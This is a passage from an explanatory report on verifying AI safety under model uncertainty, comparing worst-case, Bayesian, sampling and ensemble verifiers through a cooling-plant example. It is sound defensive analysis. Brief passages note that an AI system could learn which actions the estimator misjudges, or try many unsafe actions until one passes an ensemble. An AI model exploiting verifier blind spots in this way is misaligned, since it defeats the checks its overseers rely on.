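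Three of the agents valued each action at a fixed quantile of the posterior (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), with lower quantiles making an agent more pessimistic. Over 100 runs on the six-state chain, the 0.1-quantile agent stayed near the start and earned little more than the tiny reward, while the 0.5-quantile agent reached the right end more often. On the ten-state chain, all three stayed near the start. Because they were pessimistic about unfamiliar states, they never collected the data that would have shown those states were worth visiting. The 0.5 quantile is a median, not an average, and the experiment did not include a true worst-case agent.

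A cautious criterion can also make it harder to find a good plan. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026), a simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block into place without knowing the exact physics. Its planner scored each candidate plan by its average, highest or lowest penalty across several randomised models. Over 20 simulations, the planner did best when it used the lowest penalty, the most optimistic score. According to the paper, most plans never move the block usefully, so their penalties are nearly equal, and an optimistic score makes the few promising plans easier to find. This supports using optimistic scores to propose plans, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks them afterwards.

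Training a policy on a wider range of models doesn't reliably improve its performance in new environments. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports tests of policies trained on either a single model or one of four increasingly wide ranges of models. Each policy ran for 10 episodes in each of 15 new environments. Policies trained on a narrow range often did better than those trained on a single model, but widening the range further could undo the gain. The best width depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

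Two other experiments concern caution about chance within a model. In a maintenance problem from *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy that minimised the average of the worst costs lowered that average by less than 2 per cent, from 15.47 to 15.22, but raised the overall average cost by 35 per cent, from 6.01 to 8.13. In an asset-selling task from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026), a learner that maximised the 10 per cent quantile of its return fell short of the best expected return by a total of 229 over 2,000 episodes, compared with about 16 for a learner that maximised the expected return. Both comparisons show that protection against bad outcomes can make average results much worse, but the exact amounts are specific to these tasks.

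### Choosing among equally safe policies

Some of the usefulness lost to worst-case reasoning can be recovered without weakening the worst-case guarantee, because several policies often have the same worst case but perform differently under milder models. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose between them. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. The method finds a policy that has the best possible worst case and that no other policy strictly dominates.

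The method first computes all the policies with the best worst-case performance. Among these, it looks for the one that performs best under the most favourable model. If several tie, it compares how quickly their performance improves as the model moves away from the worst case.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid where the agent could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had a range of probabilities up to that same value. The two are equally good in the worst case, but the second may be better. In a grid of 10,000 states, the standard tool PRISM chose the second in only 21 per cent of states when that option came last in the model, and in 85 per cent when it came first. The new method chose it in every state, and the running time rose only from about 49 to 54 seconds.

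The method assumes that the uncertain probabilities are independent between states, and it helps only when policies tie exactly. It also can't make the verifier accept an action that violates the limit. If every version of slow pumping has a worst case of 0.5, the verifier still rejects them all.

### Data that separates the models

To recover more, the engineers need to find out which model is true, and some tests would help more than others. Suppose they could test each of the 1,000 plants for model 4 and slow the pumps at the 990 where it is false. The expected number of damaged plants would be 3.6 and the net saving 630, which recovers 490 of the 580 units that the average loses. A test that detected only model 3 would recover 90. A test that distinguished model 1 from model 2 would recover nothing, however much uncertainty it removed, because the action is within the limit under both.

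The engineers can test model 4 simply by slowing the pumps on an expendable copy of the plant. If the copy stays normal for an hour, model 4 is wrong. If the copy becomes hot, model 4's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.58, and the engineers should repeat the trial. The test assumes that the copy behaves like the real plant, which may be false if the danger comes from a fault in one particular valve.

The most valuable test also depends on the rule. Engineers who use the worst case or the plausible set need evidence against model 3 as well, which takes much longer to collect.

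Robot engineers face a similar choice between measuring a system and protecting against what they don't know about it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may act too cautiously even on an ordinary robot. For tasks that need precision, it advises measuring the important dynamics first and then varying only what remains uncertain.

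### Backup policies, human approval and adaptation

Dalrymple proposes a backup policy that takes over whenever the verifier can't approve the main one. The backup performs worse but meets the specification in a wider range of situations. The verifier can then check whether it is safe to take one action and switch to the backup afterwards, which is easier than showing that everything the main policy might do is safe.

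This assumes that the backup is still safe after the action. At the cooling plant, the obvious backup is full pumping, which is no longer safe once the plant is hot. The models' harm probabilities already account for a return to full speed, so this backup makes a longer plan safer but doesn't make the action itself any safer.

A backup also prevents fewer useful actions if it seldom has to take over. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a safeguard overrides a learned controller when the controller's next action looks unsafe. When the researchers made a simulated pendulum 30 per cent lighter than in training, the safeguard stepped in about 30 per cent of the time, though this varied widely. After they trained the controller on masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times the normal value, the safeguard never stepped in, and performance at the normal mass hardly changed. Such training assumes that the real mass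 lies in or near this range. A low intervention rate alone isn't evidence of safety, since a safeguard that misses dangers also seldom intervenes.

The verifier could instead pass doubtful actions to a human, but this helps only if the human has information the verifier lacks. Suppose an operator approves slow pumping at all 900 safe plants and wrongly approves it at one in ten of the others. The net saving would be about 662, close to the 720 available with full knowledge. An operator who approves everything out of habit would save only 140, the same as the average. Asking even the good operator is worthwhile only if each question costs less than about 0.66 units. Human approval therefore suits rare decisions with a lot at stake best, provided there is time to wait for an answer.

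The system can also change its policy as it learns which model is true. The operators who knew the weather in Rickard and colleagues' drone experiment benefited in this way. Song and colleagues' agent adjusts its caution over time, starting with low quantiles and raising them as data accumulate, especially for actions it has seldom tried. In RiverSwim, it reached the right-hand end sooner than an agent using posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one model at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

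However, the adaptive agent eventually becomes optimistic about unfamiliar actions. That is reasonable in RiverSwim, where a failed attempt only wastes time, but a safety verifier can't adopt the same optimism where a single attempt could be disastrous. Adaptation requires warning signs that appear before the harm, and under model 4 the first clear sign is a hot plant, which already has an even chance of damage.

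### Bypassed verifiers and licensed catastrophes

Dalrymple argues that a system's safety matters only if people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives. In his simplified model of competition between AI developers, cooperation becomes rational if verified systems can deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI and the whole effort takes less than 15 years. In the model, developers as a group could therefore give up most of that value and still prefer to cooperate. An individual operator who sees a verifier reject 900 safe actions may be less willing to accept the loss. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this problem, and argue that guaranteed-safe systems could remain competitive with systems that have no guarantee.

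Operators who bypass a strict verifier can cancel its safety benefit. Suppose the verifier rejects slow pumping at all 1,000 plants, but operators at 42 per cent of them switch it off and slow the pumps anyway. The expected number of damaged plants is then 3.6, the same as for a verifier that detects model 4 and lets the other 990 plants go ahead. The strict verifier would still give up more than half the useful actions.

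However, the average is the same whether the damage is scattered or comes from a flaw that every plant shares. If the plants all have the same design and one model is true for all of them, slowing the pumps everywhere carries a 1 per cent chance of losing about 500 plants in the same hour. Later savings may not make up for that, and if the harm can't be undone, the operators get no chance to learn from the mistake. A regulator can sometimes stop operators from switching off a verifier, but that doesn't prevent a disaster caused by an action the verifier approved.

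When plants share a design, though, operators can learn about all of them from a trial at one. They could slow the pumps at a single plant first, and if it ran normally for an hour, that would rule out model 4 for all 1,000. A verifier that checks each plant separately would miss this option and approve all 1,000 at once.

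## What the stated probability of harm means

Each rule attaches a probability to its verdict, but these probabilities describe different things. For slow pumping at the cooling plant, the full statements are:

- Worst case: under every model in the declared set, the action causes harm with probability at most 0.5.
- Posterior average: for someone who accepts the models and the prior, the probability of harm given the logs is 0.0086.
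- Plausible set: whichever model is true, there is a probability of at least 0.95 that the highest harm probability in the plausible set never falls below the true one. That highest probability is now 0.02.
- Credal set: for every prior in the 5 per cent contaminated set, the probability of harm given the logs is at most 0.0096.
- Random sample: with 90 per cent confidence, models holding at least 97.7 per cent of the posterior weight have a harm probability no higher than the worst of the 100 sampled.

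| Rule | What is random | What is fixed | What the engineers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Outcomes | The true model | The true model is in the set |
| Posterior average | Outcomes, and which model is true | The logs | The prior is reasonable |
| Plausible set | Outcomes and data | The true model and the prior | The true model's prior weight is above α/δ |
| Credal set | Outcomes, and which model is true | The logs | The set contains a reasonable prior |
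| Random sample | Outcomes, the sample, and the model met in use | The distribution over models | The draws are independent, and the model met in use comes from the same distribution |

The average of 0.0086 accounts for uncertainty about which model is true. The plausible set's bound of 0.02 has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, which the 0.02 doesn't include. A worst-case bound also leaves out some chance of being too low if the engineers estimate its set of models from data, because the set might miss the true model.

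### Two meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to a procedure or to a belief, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. In the classical sense, 99 per cent confidence means that a testing procedure gives a correct bound at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the true failure rate. In the Bayesian sense, it means that someone who has seen the test results assigns a 99 per cent probability to this particular bound being correct.

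Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. This supports 99 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the classical sense, this means that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that many tests only about 1 per cent of the time. A Bayesian with a uniform prior also arrives at 99 per cent. But an engineer who was 99 per cent sure before the tests that the failure rate was 0.0011, and otherwise thought it was 0.0001, would still put the chance that it exceeds 0.001 at about one half afterwards.

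### Adding up harm, coverage and confidence

A guarantee from a random sample contains three numbers. The harm probability is at most *L* in each passing model, at most a share *e* of models fail, and the chance that the sample misled the verifier about this share is at most *d*. We can combine them if the deployed environment is itself an independent draw from the sampled distribution. Harm then requires at least one of three events:

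1. The sample was misleading, and more than a share *e* of models fail. This has probability at most *d*.
2. The sample was not misleading, but the deployed environment is one of those that fail. This has probability at most *e*.
3. The deployed environment passes, but harm occurs by chance. This has probability at most *L*.

The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than their sum, so the total probability of harm is at most

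*L* + *e* + *d*.

Suppose 1,000 sampled models all pass at *L* = 0.001, and the engineers want 99.9 per cent confidence. Then *d* is 0.001, and the scenario theorem gives *e* = 1 − 0.001^(1/1,000), or about 0.0069. *L*, *d* and *e* add up to about 0.0089, nearly nine times the harm probability checked in each model.

| Change | *L* | *e* | *d* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.001 | 0.0089 |
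| Prove an *L* ten times smaller | 0.0001 | 0.0069 | 0.001 | 0.0080 |
| Sample ten times as many models | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| Lower the confidence to 90% | 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.1 | 0.1033 |

Most of the total comes from sampling, so proving a smaller *L* barely reduces it. Lowering the confidence reduces *e* but greatly increases the total. With 1,000 samples, 99.9 per cent is close to the best choice, because a higher confidence would add more to *e* than it would take from *d*.

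The sum treats harm as certain in every failing model. If the engineers can show that no model has a harm probability above 0.5, they can halve the contribution of *e*.

The engineers can also get a lower figure by calculating the probability that the verifier accepts the system and harm then follows. The 1,000 sampled environments and the deployed one make 1,001 draws. The verifier can accept the system and the system then fail in deployment only if the deployed environment is the only one of the 1,001 that fails. By symmetry, the probability of this is at most 1/1,001. Adding *L* gives a total of about 0.002, half of which comes from *L*. This figure is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn, whereas *e* and *d* limit how wrong they are likely to be when they rely on a single sample.

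### When doubt outweighs the claim

The same problem arises whenever somebody makes a strong claim with less than complete confidence. Let *y* be the failure probability that an expert claims as an upper limit, and let *x* be the expert's doubt about that claim. If the claim is true, the system fails with probability at most *y*, and if it is false, failure might be certain. Bishop and colleagues therefore bound the expert's overall probability of failure by

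(1 − *x*) · *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This bound cannot be lower than *x*, however small *y* is. To support a bound of 0.001 with a claim of 0.0001, the expert needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the claim.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use a less extreme assumption about false claims. In their example, a certifier is 99 per cent confident that an aircraft's probability of catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than one in 1,000. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure on the next flight is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that such claims often prove wrong despite intensive and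 expensive analysis.

Safe operation reduces this doubt slowly. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in a claimed accident probability of 0.00001 per demand needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case bound falls to 0.0001.

### Accepting an action and then suffering harm

A guardrail based on the plausible set accepts an action if its highest harm probability in the set is at most *C*. Suppose the true model stays in the set. Then the true harm probability of any accepted action is also at most *C*. Bengio and colleagues' theorem puts the probability that the true model ever leaves the set at no more than δ. For any one decision, the probability that the guardrail accepts the action and harm follows is therefore at most

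δ + *C*.

With δ = 0.05 and the plant's limit of 0.01, this is 0.06, six times the limit. The engineers could reduce δ, but model 4 returns to the plausible set if δ is 0.04 or below.

The probability of harm *given* that the guardrail has accepted an action can be much higher than the sum. Suppose a guardrail accepts the action in one in ten of the histories that the true model could produce. All the misleading histories, with a total probability of up to 0.05, might be among them, so the probability of harm after acceptance could be as high as 0.05/0.1 + 0.01 = 0.51. A strict guardrail can therefore have a low overall rate of harm even if many of its rare acceptances are mistakes.

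### Repeated decisions

Because the plausible set's guarantee holds at all times, δ counts only once, however many actions the system takes. The risk that *C* allows accumulates, as it did in the exploding bandit. Over *n* accepted actions, the probability of any harm is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − *C*)^*n*.

For the bandit's 25 steps at *C* = 0.1, *C* alone contributes the 0.93 calculated earlier. To keep the total for 10,000 actions below 0.01, the engineers could allow 0.005 for δ and divide the other 0.005 among the actions. The probability of harm from each action could then be at most 0.0000005.

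Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which doubt about the model accumulates too. A policy provably meets its specification for *n* steps relative to the world model, but the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. (Here *e* is no longer a share of models.) They conclude that the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this is only about 0.37. The proof gives no assurance for the remaining 0.63. That figure is not a probability of harm, since a policy may be safe even where the model is wrong.

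The formula assumes that each step brings a new chance of error, with probability at most *e* even if the model has been right so far. Suppose instead that the model has a permanent flaw with probability 0.0001 and is otherwise always right. The error probability at each step is again 0.0001, but the assurance is 0.9999 for any number of steps. If the model is certain to be wrong at exactly one of the 10,000 steps, and the error is equally likely to fall on any of them, the error probability per step is still 0.0001 but the assurance is zero. A per-step error probability therefore means little unless the engineers also state how errors at different steps are related.

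The risk over repeated use also depends on whether the environment changes. Suppose a drone passes the earlier test with 1,000 sampled models, where *L* now applies to each flight, and then makes 100 flights. *e* counts only once if the drone stays in one environment, but it accumulates along with *L* if every flight takes place in a new one.

| Bound on the probability of any harm in 100 flights | *L* = 0.001 | *L* = 0.0001 |
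|---|---|---|
| Same environment throughout | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| New environment for each flight | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A smaller *L* is very useful if the drone keeps flying in the same environment, although it made little difference for a single flight.

Bishop and colleagues warn against compounding a failure bound over many demands when the bound already includes doubt about the expert's claim. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. By their formula, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 0.0101. Compounding this over 1,000 demands would give a survival probability of only 0.00004. But if the expert's claim is false, it is false from the start, so the doubt should count only once. The worst-case survival probability is therefore 0.99 × 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.896. Compounding is conservative here, but it would make an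 acceptable system look almost certain to fail.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a system survives future demands after it has been tested. If the system in this example handles 1,000 demands without failing, the worst-case probability that it survives the next 1,000 rises from 0.896 to about 0.903. The most pessimistic assumption is now that, if the claim is false, the system fails about once in 1,250 demands, which is rare enough to pass the tests quite often but frequent enough to cause failures later. Before testing, the most pessimistic assumption was that a false claim meant certain failure, but such a system would have failed the tests. These calculations assume independent demands, and the paper cites earlier work in which small departures from independence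 had a large effect.

### What a regulator should require

Regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the United Kingdom. Its software protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 0.0001 per demand. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Later tests supported it with high confidence. But when the regulators accepted it, it was unclear how confident they needed to be, or how to include the remaining doubt in the plant's overall risk. A later study group discussed requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but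 by 2011 nobody had adopted this requirement.

Engineering standards only partly address this gap. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, which gives a failure probability with a confidence bound. Bishop and colleagues had criticised the 2000 edition for giving no guidance on how much evidence would justify a particular confidence in its safety levels.

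Developers have begun to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They distinguish a probability within a claim from confidence in the claim, using weather forecasting as a comparison. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, the 95 per cent confidence describes the forecasting process and is separate from any probability in the forecast.

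Barrett and colleagues take their method from *Assurance 2.0* (2020). If the claims supporting a deductive argument are independent, the method multiplies the confidence in each. Otherwise it can add up the doubts, which is safe but often very conservative. For a small part of the cyber argument with only seven components, 95 per cent confidence overall required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component under either calculation. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, although several different arguments for the same claim might help.

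Doubts about a verifier's assumptions can be much larger than the risk it calculates. If a safety case gives 95 per cent confidence in the assumptions behind the total of 0.0089, the overall bound on harm is about 0.059, and about 85 per cent of that bound comes from doubt about the assumptions.

Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI, and recommended that somebody develop them. They also recommended that people outside the company look for flaws in the safety case. Such guidelines could require developers to state:

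- the limit on harm, and whether it applies to an action, a mission or the whole period of use
- the set or distribution of models, and why the deployed environment should belong to it
- the share of models the guarantee leaves out, and how much harm they could cause
- the chance that the data or the sample misled the verifier, and whether this describes a procedure or a belief
- the number of actions and systems covered, and which errors they might share
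- the remaining doubt about the assumptions

The period of use matters because people usually want to know whether a system will be safe for as long as they use it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) therefore considers the probability that software handles a given number of demands, such as flights, without failing, and takes into account the chance that it has no faults.

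The number of systems matters because Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications to reflect the risks society is willing to accept, such as a certain number of serious accidents per year. If 1,000 systems each take 10,000 actions a year, a harm probability of one in a million per action allows an average of ten harmful actions a year. As with the plants that share a design, a regulator would also need to know whether failures are likely to happen together.

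For the drone that meets new weather on every flight, a developer could truthfully report a harm probability of at most 0.001 with 99.9 per cent confidence. To report the risk more fully, the developer would add that this limit may not hold in up to 0.69 per cent of weather conditions, and that the upper bound on the probability of any harm in 100 flights is 0.55.

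## What can be computed, and ensembles of learned models

Computing the probability that one policy causes harm in one ordinary MDP takes polynomial time, so the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Averaging over four models or checking a thousand samples means repeating that calculation for each one. An infinite set of models can't be checked one at a time, so the time needed to find the worst case depends on the set's shape.

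| Models over which the verifier checks one policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| A list or sample of *N* models | *N* times the cost of one |
| A rectangular set of intervals, or of many other convex shapes | Polynomial |
| A parametric model, with the number of parameters fixed in advance | Polynomial |
| A parametric model with any number of parameters | NP-hard |
| A non-rectangular set described by linear inequalities | Strongly NP-hard |

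For an NP-hard problem, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

### When the worst case is easy

The polynomial result for convex rectangular sets comes from Puggelli, Li and colleagues, in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013). Their algorithm finds the highest harm probability over all policies and all models in the set. To check a single policy, engineers delete the actions it doesn't use. The result depends on four conditions:

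- The set is rectangular.
- A transition that is impossible in one model is impossible in all of them.
- The distributions allowed for each state and action form a convex set, and a related function (the dual, explained below) is convex too. Intervals, ellipsoids and likelihood regions all qualify.
- The specification has no deadline. With a deadline of *k* steps, the time grows in proportion to *k*.

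The second condition matters because harm can change abruptly when a transition disappears. A machine that fails each hour with probability *p* is certain to fail eventually for any *p* above 0, but never fails if *p* is 0. Without the condition, a verifier might have to treat such cases separately. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, count 3^*k* cases for a simple model with *k* parameters, or 59,049 for ten parameters.

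The deadline matters when transition probabilities are uncertain because nature may choose new ones at every step, so a verifier has to compute the steps one at a time. For a known Markov chain, it can find the distribution over states after a million steps by squaring the transition matrix about 20 times.

The method replaces the search for the worst distribution with a search for a number λ. Let *x* be the harm probability from each next state, and *l* and *u* the lower and upper bounds on the probability of going there. For any λ, the worst-case harm is at most

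λ + Σ *u* · max(*x* − λ, 0) − Σ *l* · max(λ − *x*, 0), with the sums over all next states.

The smallest value of this expression over all λ is exactly the worst case. For the cooling plant's faster pump setting, λ = 0 gives 0.15, λ = 1 gives 0.125 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.10, the worst case found earlier by sorting. A badly chosen λ can only make the bound too high. Puggelli and colleagues put the harm probabilities and the λs for all states into one optimisation problem, which is a linear program when the uncertainty is given as intervals.

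They timed the method on a protocol that several computers use to agree on a decision, and compared it with PRISM, which checked a single model without uncertainty.

| States plus transitions | Worst case over the set | PRISM, one model |
|---|---|---|
| 47,132 | 2.1 s | 196 s |
| 97,888 | 8.3 s | 1 s |
| 1,979,488 | 2,689 s | over an hour |
| 14,211,904 | over an hour | 1,860 s |

Checking a whole set of models was sometimes faster than checking one, because the two programs used different algorithms. In a second protocol, which assigns network addresses, the probability of missing a deadline was up to about 15 times as high when the model included uncertainty as when it did not.

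Finding the safest policy is harder than checking one, because the policy and nature now work against each other. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this problem for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. If the set is fully rectangular and described by linear inequalities, evaluating a given policy takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any policy reaches a required value is in NP, so a verifier can quickly confirm a proposed solution. But a polynomial-time method for finding one would also solve parity games, a class of games on graphs with no known polynomial-time solution. If the discount factor is fixed in advance, a polynomial-time method does exist. This suits a safety verifier, since the AI system can do the difficult search and the verifier only has to check the result.

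### Shared causes make it hard

Rectangular sets are often too pessimistic, and the sets that fit data most closely often aren't rectangular. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that, unless P = NP, no method can find the worst case over non-rectangular sets in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. The best one can hope for is time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If the time is proportional to 1/ε, each extra digit multiplies it by ten.

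The hardness result is for the worst case, and some useful sets may be easier. The proof uses a set with many linear constraints that link different states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with one overall limit on how far the probabilities deviate from their estimates. The hardness proof doesn't cover these sets, although they are also non-rectangular.

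Winkler and colleagues study whether any parameter values in a parametric model push the probability of an event above a threshold. For a Markov chain, which is what remains once the policy is chosen, this takes polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed. But that number appears in the exponent, so the method soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. If the number of parameters is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard. Deciding whether the probability can be *at least* the threshold is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

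Sampling avoids this difficulty because each draw gives an ordinary MDP. At the speed Badings and colleagues reported for their larger circuit, which has 865,592 states, checking 6,905 samples would take about 18 minutes, and several computers could share the work. However, the sample may still miss the worst model.

### Which way a shortcut errs

A verifier that can't compute the exact worst case can instead compute a number guaranteed to be at least as high. Robust value iteration does this for a non-rectangular set. For the drone with two gaps, it gave 0.81, while the exact worst case was 0.25. Such a method is *sound*, meaning it never accepts an action that exceeds the limit under some model in the set, though it may reject safe actions.

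Alternatively, the verifier can search for the worst model and report the highest harm it finds. If the search is incomplete, this number may be too low, and the verifier may accept a dangerous action. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) describes a local search that solves a series of simpler, convex problems. Local search works well for designers who want parameter values that meet a specification, because they can check any values it finds. But a verifier must show that no values violate the specification, and a failed search doesn't prove that.

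Suppose the cooling plant runs for 30 hours, each of which is warm with the same unknown probability *p*, independently of the others. A warm first hour followed by a cool second one causes damage with probability 0.02, and 30 warm hours in a row cause damage half the time. The harm probability is

0.02 · *p*(1 − *p*) + 0.5 · *p*³⁰.

A program that starts at *p* = 0.3 and keeps moving toward greater harm will stop at *p* = 0.5. The harm there is 0.005, so the verifier accepts the action, even though the harm at *p* = 1 is 0.5. Every start below about 0.78 leads to the lower peak, so five random starts all miss the higher one with probability 0.29. Engineers could find the second peak by plotting the curve, but they can't plot a function of 900 parameters.

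Some searches have a known limit on their error. Li and colleagues prove such a limit for their approximate method, and it grows as the set becomes less rectangular. If engineers can calculate the limit for a search, they can add it to the result to get a sound bound.

Incomplete searches are most dangerous for rules that use a maximum. If a verifier overlooks a model with posterior weight *w*, the average changes by at most *w*, so adding *w* restores a safe bound. But the maximum can change by almost any amount, however small *w* is. At the plant, overlooking model 4 lowers the average from 0.0086 to 0.0036 and the maximum from 0.5 to 0.02.

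### Finding a cautious model with a neural network

The verifier also has to search for the plausible set, because it must find every model with enough posterior weight. In the earlier example with a million equally weighted models, a model could belong to the set with a weight of only about 0.00000005. The verifier would need about 60 million random draws from the posterior to have a 95 per cent chance of finding such a model.

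Bengio and colleagues suggest searching at a low "temperature", which makes the highest-scoring models more likely to be drawn. For instance, if the verifier drew each of the plant's models in proportion to its posterior weight times its harm probability, model 4 would come up in 58 per cent of draws instead of 1 per cent. Squaring the products first, which halves the temperature, would raise this to 83 per cent.

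To make such draws quickly, Bengio and colleagues propose *amortised inference*, which trains a neural network in advance to estimate posteriors or draw models from them. A common way to train it is to pick a model from the prior, simulate data from it and have the network infer the model from the data. After many repetitions, the network can process real data in a single pass. Bengio and colleagues take recent work on causal structures and language models as a sign that this is feasible.

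The estimates are reliable only if the real data resemble the simulations and the network has learned the posterior accurately. Rare models are the hardest to learn because a model with a prior weight of one in a million appears about once in a million simulations. If the network gives model 4 a weight of 0.002 instead of 0.01, the average falls from 0.0086 to 0.0046. With δ = 0.03, model 4 also drops out of the plausible set, and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The AI system might learn which actions the estimator misjudges, a problem that Bengio and colleagues leave open.

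### Training an ensemble and using disagreement

Nobody can write out a list of world models for a robot with a camera, so developers train neural networks to predict what follows each action. An *ensemble* is a group of such networks, often about five, trained on the same task. Each member learns to give high probability to the next states recorded in the logs. The members start from different random weights, and each may also get a different random resample of the logs. Their predictions usually agree where there is plenty of data. Where data is sparse, they may extrapolate differently, and their disagreement serves as a warning.

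There are two main ways to use this warning. One is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − κ · disagreement,

where κ sets how cautious the system is. MOPO, a well-known method for learning policies from logs, uses a penalty of this kind, based on the members' own estimates of their uncertainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, list it as a representative defence against errors in predicted dynamics. The other way is a veto, which blocks an action if the disagreement is above a threshold or if any member predicts too much harm.

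The penalty can't enforce a limit on harm. With κ = 5, a disagreement of 0.3 reduces a predicted reward of 1 to an adjusted reward of −0.5. The same disagreement reduces a predicted reward of 10 only to 8.5, so the system still takes the action. The veto applies the worst-case rule to the five models by using the most pessimistic member's prediction. This does enforce a limit, but only relative to the members' predictions.

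### Why five networks are not a posterior

An ensemble's members differ because of random starting weights and resampling, and ordinary training does not make each type of model appear in proportion to its posterior weight. Even with five true posterior draws, the worst would cover only 63 per cent of the posterior weight at 90 per cent confidence, by the formula for sampled models. Five draws from the plant's posterior would miss model 4 about 95 per cent of the time.

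Five networks also do not form an uncertainty set with known confidence, because the range of their predictions, unlike Hoeffding's interval, has no known error probability. Suppose the networks predict that an action's harm probability is 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.006. All five predictions are below the plant's limit of 0.01, but the true value could still be 0.02.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. The networks are trained on the same data, usually with the same architecture and objective. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained to predict reward may not distinguish between two situations that differ in a way that matters for safety. Every member could then miss the same warning sign, and their disagreement would be low where the ensemble is wrong. Wang and colleagues also warn that the world model and the system that selects or scores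 actions can fail together if they share data or internal representations.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot identifies a fast shortcut that it has rarely used, and its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. A verifier should mark this route as uncertified, even if the models in an ensemble all predicted that it was clear.

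Optimisation makes shared errors more dangerous, because a planner favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If each of an ensemble's five members wrongly approves one unsafe action in ten, independently of the others, all five approve only one in 100,000. But if a gap in the logs makes every member wrongly approve the same 1 per cent of unsafe actions, the ensemble approves about one in 100, and 50 members would do hardly any better. An AI system that tried a few hundred unsafe but profitable actions would then probably find one that passes.

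### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* uses data held back from training to measure how wrong a model's predictions are. Suppose an ensemble predicts the plant's temperature, and the engineers have 199 hours of logs that it hasn't seen:

1. For each hour, calculate the absolute error of the prediction.
2. Sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest as the margin.
3. Predict that the next temperature will lie within this margin of the ensemble's estimate.

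The interval contains the actual temperature with at least 95 per cent probability. In general, with *n* held-out cases and an error probability δ, the margin is the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The method needs no prior, and the guarantee holds however poor the ensemble is, though a poor ensemble produces wide intervals.

The main assumption is that the new case is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning it was equally likely to occupy any position among them. A change in the environment breaks this assumption, and so does an AI system that chooses actions because the predictions for them look favourable. Engineers can recalibrate on data from the new policy, but to collect those data they have to run the policy before they've approved it.

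The 95 per cent is also an average over all cases. If 1 per cent of hours are dangerous, the intervals could be wrong in every one of them without violating the guarantee. A smaller error probability needs much more data. For δ = 0.0001, the engineers need at least 9,999 held-out cases. The interval covers an outcome such as the next temperature, not the true world model, so the engineers can't simply treat it as an uncertainty set.

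### Credal neural networks

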